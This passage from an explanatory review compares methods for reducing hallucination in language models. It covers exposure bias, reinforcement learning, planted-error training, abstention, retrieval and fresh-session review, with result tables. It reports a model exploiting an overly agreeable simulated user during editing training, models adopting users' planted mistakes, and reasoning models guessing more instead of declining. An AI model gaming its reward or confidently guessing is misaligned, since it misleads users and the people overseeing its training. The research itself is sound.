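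Two of their findings support the exposure bias explanation. With either loss, students trained on their own prefixes did about 10–15% better on arithmetic puzzles harder than those in training. The second finding involves longer answers. The teacher's answers in the main tasks averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, which leaves little room for errors to build up. When the researchers switched to maths problems with answers averaging 622 tokens, the student trained on its own text with reverse KL scored highest. They ran each setting only once, so they call this result suggestive.

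Neither study counted false claims in long factual answers. But once the loss was the same, the source of the prefixes hardly mattered for recalling facts, which is where many first errors occur.

### Reinforcement learning on whole answers

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text, but with one score for the whole answer. After the question, the model continues from its own words instead of a human-written prefix, so the mismatch behind exposure bias is gone on the questions used in training.

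Reasoning models get a great deal of this training. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on the models' written reasoning. If exposure bias were the main cause of hallucination, these models should hallucinate very little. The card gives results for SimpleQA and for PersonQA, a set of questions about public facts about people.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
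|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA: hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| PersonQA: correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA: hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |

Hallucination rates were high for both o3 and o4-mini, and o3's rate on PersonQA was twice that of the older o1. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's results to its size, since smaller models know less. It observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both right and wrong, and said the cause needed more research.

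o3 declined to answer far fewer PersonQA questions than o1. If OpenAI's hallucination rate is a share of all questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 left 8%. If it is a share of only the questions the model tried to answer, the figures are 44% and 12%. OpenAI doesn't specify which it is. In both cases, o3's extra answers were wrong more often than o1's usual ones. A greater willingness to guess easily explains this pattern, while exposure bias doesn't explain why a model would stop saying "I don't know".

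The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o1 had it too. Most of the training may also have been on maths and code, where a program can check the result. A model could then have had a lot of training in continuing its own algebra but little in continuing a biography it had started. So the system card rules out the simple prediction that training a model on its own text nearly removes hallucination, but not the narrower prediction that it does so for the kinds of text used in training.

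GPT-5-mini gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini, mainly because it declined to answer far more often. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, advanced models recalled stored facts better when they reasoned first, so a long stretch of a model's own text before the answer can improve recall.

The experiments by Kang and colleagues come closer to a direct test of exposure bias, because both of their reinforcement learning runs trained Llama 2 on its own text but used different reward models. The share of true facts rose roughly three to four times as much with the reward model that marked down claims on unfamiliar subjects as with the one that overrated them. If the model's own prefixes had been the main problem, both runs should have gained most of the benefit. The reward model that overrated claims may have encouraged some false ones and so hidden part of the benefit, but the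 size of the difference still suggests that the improvement depends largely on what the reward penalizes.

### Practice with mistakes in the prefix

Training a model on its own text can still expose it to few mistakes, particularly if the training questions are easy. Some researchers therefore deliberately add errors to the training prefixes. Shen and colleagues argue for a related change but don't test it: fine-tuning would give more weight in the loss to tokens that redirect a faulty answer toward a correct one.

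In a test, Nam and colleagues trained three small models with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, using a program to check the answers. In one version, the prompt contained only the question. In the other, the conversation already included wrong answers, and training rewarded the model for answering correctly despite them. The table gives accuracy on science questions when the prompt contained either three earlier wrong answers from the assistant or a wrong suggestion from the user.

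| Model and source of the error | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, assistant | 55% | 71% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 2B, user | 57% | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, assistant | 87% | 84% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, user | 72% | 14% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, assistant | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Qwen3 4B, user | 92% | 93% | 95% |

Both versions trained the models on their own answers, so comparing them in the table separates the effect of practice with their own text from the effect of practice with errors. Practice with their own text alone did not reliably protect the models, and Qwen2.5 became far more likely to adopt a user's mistake. Practice with errors helped almost everywhere there was room to improve. Across all models and tasks, it raised accuracy relative to ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 43% after errors planted in the assistant's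 text and 60% after errors planted in the user's.

The planted errors were wrong options picked at random, and they did not share the models' own style. Practice with them still helped, which suggests that the problem comes from the content of the prefix, regardless of who wrote it. This is closer to the self-evidence view than to exposure bias.

Some of the gain may also come from a shortcut. If the planted answer is always wrong in training, a model can learn never to choose it. On a set of very hard four-option science questions, Gemma's accuracy after three assistant errors rose from 4% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 34% with planted errors. Ruling out the planted option and guessing among the other three would give 33%.

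The benefit also didn't reliably carry over to conversations where the models retried after real failures. Nam and colleagues point out that the planted-error training restores an ability the model already had. A model that has just failed on its own may be unable to solve the problem whatever prefix it is given.

Wang and colleagues, who derived the quadratic bound for conversations, changed the source of the earlier turns instead. They trained Gemma 3 4B as a maths tutor and as an editor, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final result. In one version, each conversation began with a fixed log. In another, the model wrote all its own turns and a second model played the user.

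| Training | Maths tutoring, accuracy | Document editing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Fixed logs | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Own conversations, ordinary simulated user | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Own conversations, retrained simulated user | 91.5% | 34.6 |

In tutoring, training on the model's own conversations cut the error rate from 15% to between 8.5% and 10.7%. This is some of the better evidence that a mismatch between the prefixes seen in training and those the model generates does harm, and it comes from long interactions with many chances to go wrong, where the theory predicts the harm. Still, more than half of the errors remained. Each setting was run three times, and the 10.7% figure varied by several points between runs.

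In editing, letting the model write its own history during training made it worse than no training at all. The ordinary simulated user was too agreeable. According to Wang and colleagues, such simulated users accept bad edits that a person would reject, and the model learns to exploit this. Retraining the simulated user on conversations with a more demanding simulated user fixed the problem. Letting the model write its own history thus also changes the feedback it receives, and the feedback can matter more than the history. The study measured correct solutions and similarity to a target document, not false statements.

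### Rewards for declining

Other methods reduce hallucination without changing the mismatch between training and generation prefixes. In the cleanest example, Kang and colleagues got a model to decline unfamiliar questions by changing only the reward for "I don't know".

A model that declines to answer when its confidence is low will also withhold some correct answers. Suppose its confidence is 95% on 40 questions, 50% on another 30 and 10% on a further 30, and that these figures are accurate. If it answers everything, it gets 56 right and 44 wrong. If it answers only when its confidence is above 60%, it gets 38 right and 2 wrong and leaves 60 unanswered, which avoids 42 wrong answers but loses 18 correct ones.

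Real models show a similar trade-off. In the February 2026 test in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The reported accuracies and penalised scores imply the following shares, which may be off by a percentage point or two because of rounding.

| Model | Correct: without check → with check | Wrong: without → with | Unanswered: without → with |
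|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

Three of the four models made about two-thirds fewer false statements without additional training. For GPT-5, the method removed about 30 wrong answers for every 7 right ones. It works because many of the wrong answers changed from one attempt to the next, as one would expect if the models were guessing at facts they hadn't learned. This doesn't prove that the models were guessing, since reasoning that drifts at random could also reach a different answer each time.

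Abstention can in principle remove errors whatever their cause, provided the model can identify which answers are doubtful. Its success is therefore good evidence that models often have usable information about their own uncertainty but don't use it when answering, and weaker evidence about why they were uncertain or wrong.

### Supplying the facts

Retrieval directly addresses missing knowledge. A search system finds documents related to the question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can copy a birthplace instead of guessing one. Retrieval leaves training unchanged, but it adds human-written text to the prefix, so an improvement could in theory come partly from the model's own text making up a smaller share of what it reads. This hardly matters for a short answer, because the model has written little or nothing when it has to choose the fact.

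Fine-tuning on the missing facts is another way to supply them, and it leaves the prefix mismatch fully in place because it uses teacher forcing. It raised the score of Tang and Yang's knowledge teacher on the questions about 2026 from 11% to 85%. The test reused the training questions, so the result shows only memorisation, but arbitrary facts have to be memorised. The fine-tuning also lowered the model's maths score from 17.4% to 13.9%, and Gekhman and colleagues found that memorising new facts can damage recall of old ones.

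The hallucinations that remain after a model is given the facts are also informative about causes. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Llama's long summaries became less faithful towards the end even though the model had been given the documents. Exposure bias, over-reliance on the model's own text, and difficulty with long documents are all possible explanations for that decline.

### Choosing different words and checking them afterwards

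Changes to decoding affect how the program picks tokens but leave the network unchanged. They are poor tests of what causes hallucination, because choosing a different token removes an error directly and also changes the prefix for every later token. When Chakrabarti uses a larger model to guide decoding, the larger model's knowledge may also account for much of the benefit. Wang and Sennrich reduced hallucination in their translation models by narrowing the beam, without changing the training, so at least that part of the problem came from the search for a probable sentence.

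Checking an answer in a new conversation removes the prefix. GPT-4's rejection of its own false factors suggests that this should work well. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested it on 30 items (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed them either in the session that had produced them or in a new one containing only the finished text.

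| Review | Planted errors found | Reported problems that were planted errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

F1 combines the first two columns into one score. A review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a single review there. Song initially reported an advantage over the single review as well, but withdrew that claim after finding that one run's records could not be verified. The advantage is statistically significant only if that run is included.

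If Claude's own conversation had kept it from noticing errors, removing that conversation should have helped much more. Claude found 48% of the factual errors in a fresh session and 50% in the old one. However, the errors were planted, so Claude had never argued for them, whereas GPT-4 had argued for its own. A fresh conversation may help most with claims that a model invented to defend an earlier mistake. Claude missed more than 70% of all the errors in each session, so a fresh check can't replace getting the claim right the first time.

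The effects in the table below come from different tasks and measures, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Method | Cause it acts on | Change to the prefixes | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled sampling | Exposure bias, with a faulty target | Training mixes true tokens with the model's own | Caption score 28.8 → 30.6, but 11.2 with own tokens only |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | Exposure bias and wrong turns in reasoning | Training uses the model's own text | New maths problems 17.4% → 23.9%; facts from 2026 11.3% → 9.6% |
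| Own prefixes instead of the teacher's, forward KL | Exposure bias alone | Training uses the model's own text | Recall of new facts 54.1% with either |
| Reinforcement learning on whole answers | Exposure bias and whatever the reward punishes | Training uses the model's own text | True facts in biographies up 6 or 17 points, depending on the reward |
| Reinforcement learning with planted errors | Reliance on false claims in the prefix | Training prompts contain errors | Accuracy after such errors 43–60% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning |
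| Reinforcement learning on own conversations | Exposure bias across turns | Model writes its own earlier turns | Tutoring errors 15% → 8.5% with a realistic simulated user |
| Abstaining when two answers disagree | Guessing | None | GPT-5's wrong answers 44% → 14%; unanswered 7% → 44% |
| Fine-tuning on the missing facts | Missing knowledge | None | 11% → 85% on the same questions |
| Retrieval | Missing knowledge | Adds human text before the answer | Support for claims in long summaries of supplied documents still falls, 0.76 → 0.61 |
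| Guidance from a larger model while writing | Missing knowledge and spreading errors | Different tokens enter the prefix | 35–74% fewer false claims in the rest of the answer |
| Review in a fresh session | Influence of the earlier conversation | Removes the earlier conversation | F1 28.6%, against 27.1% for one review in the same session |
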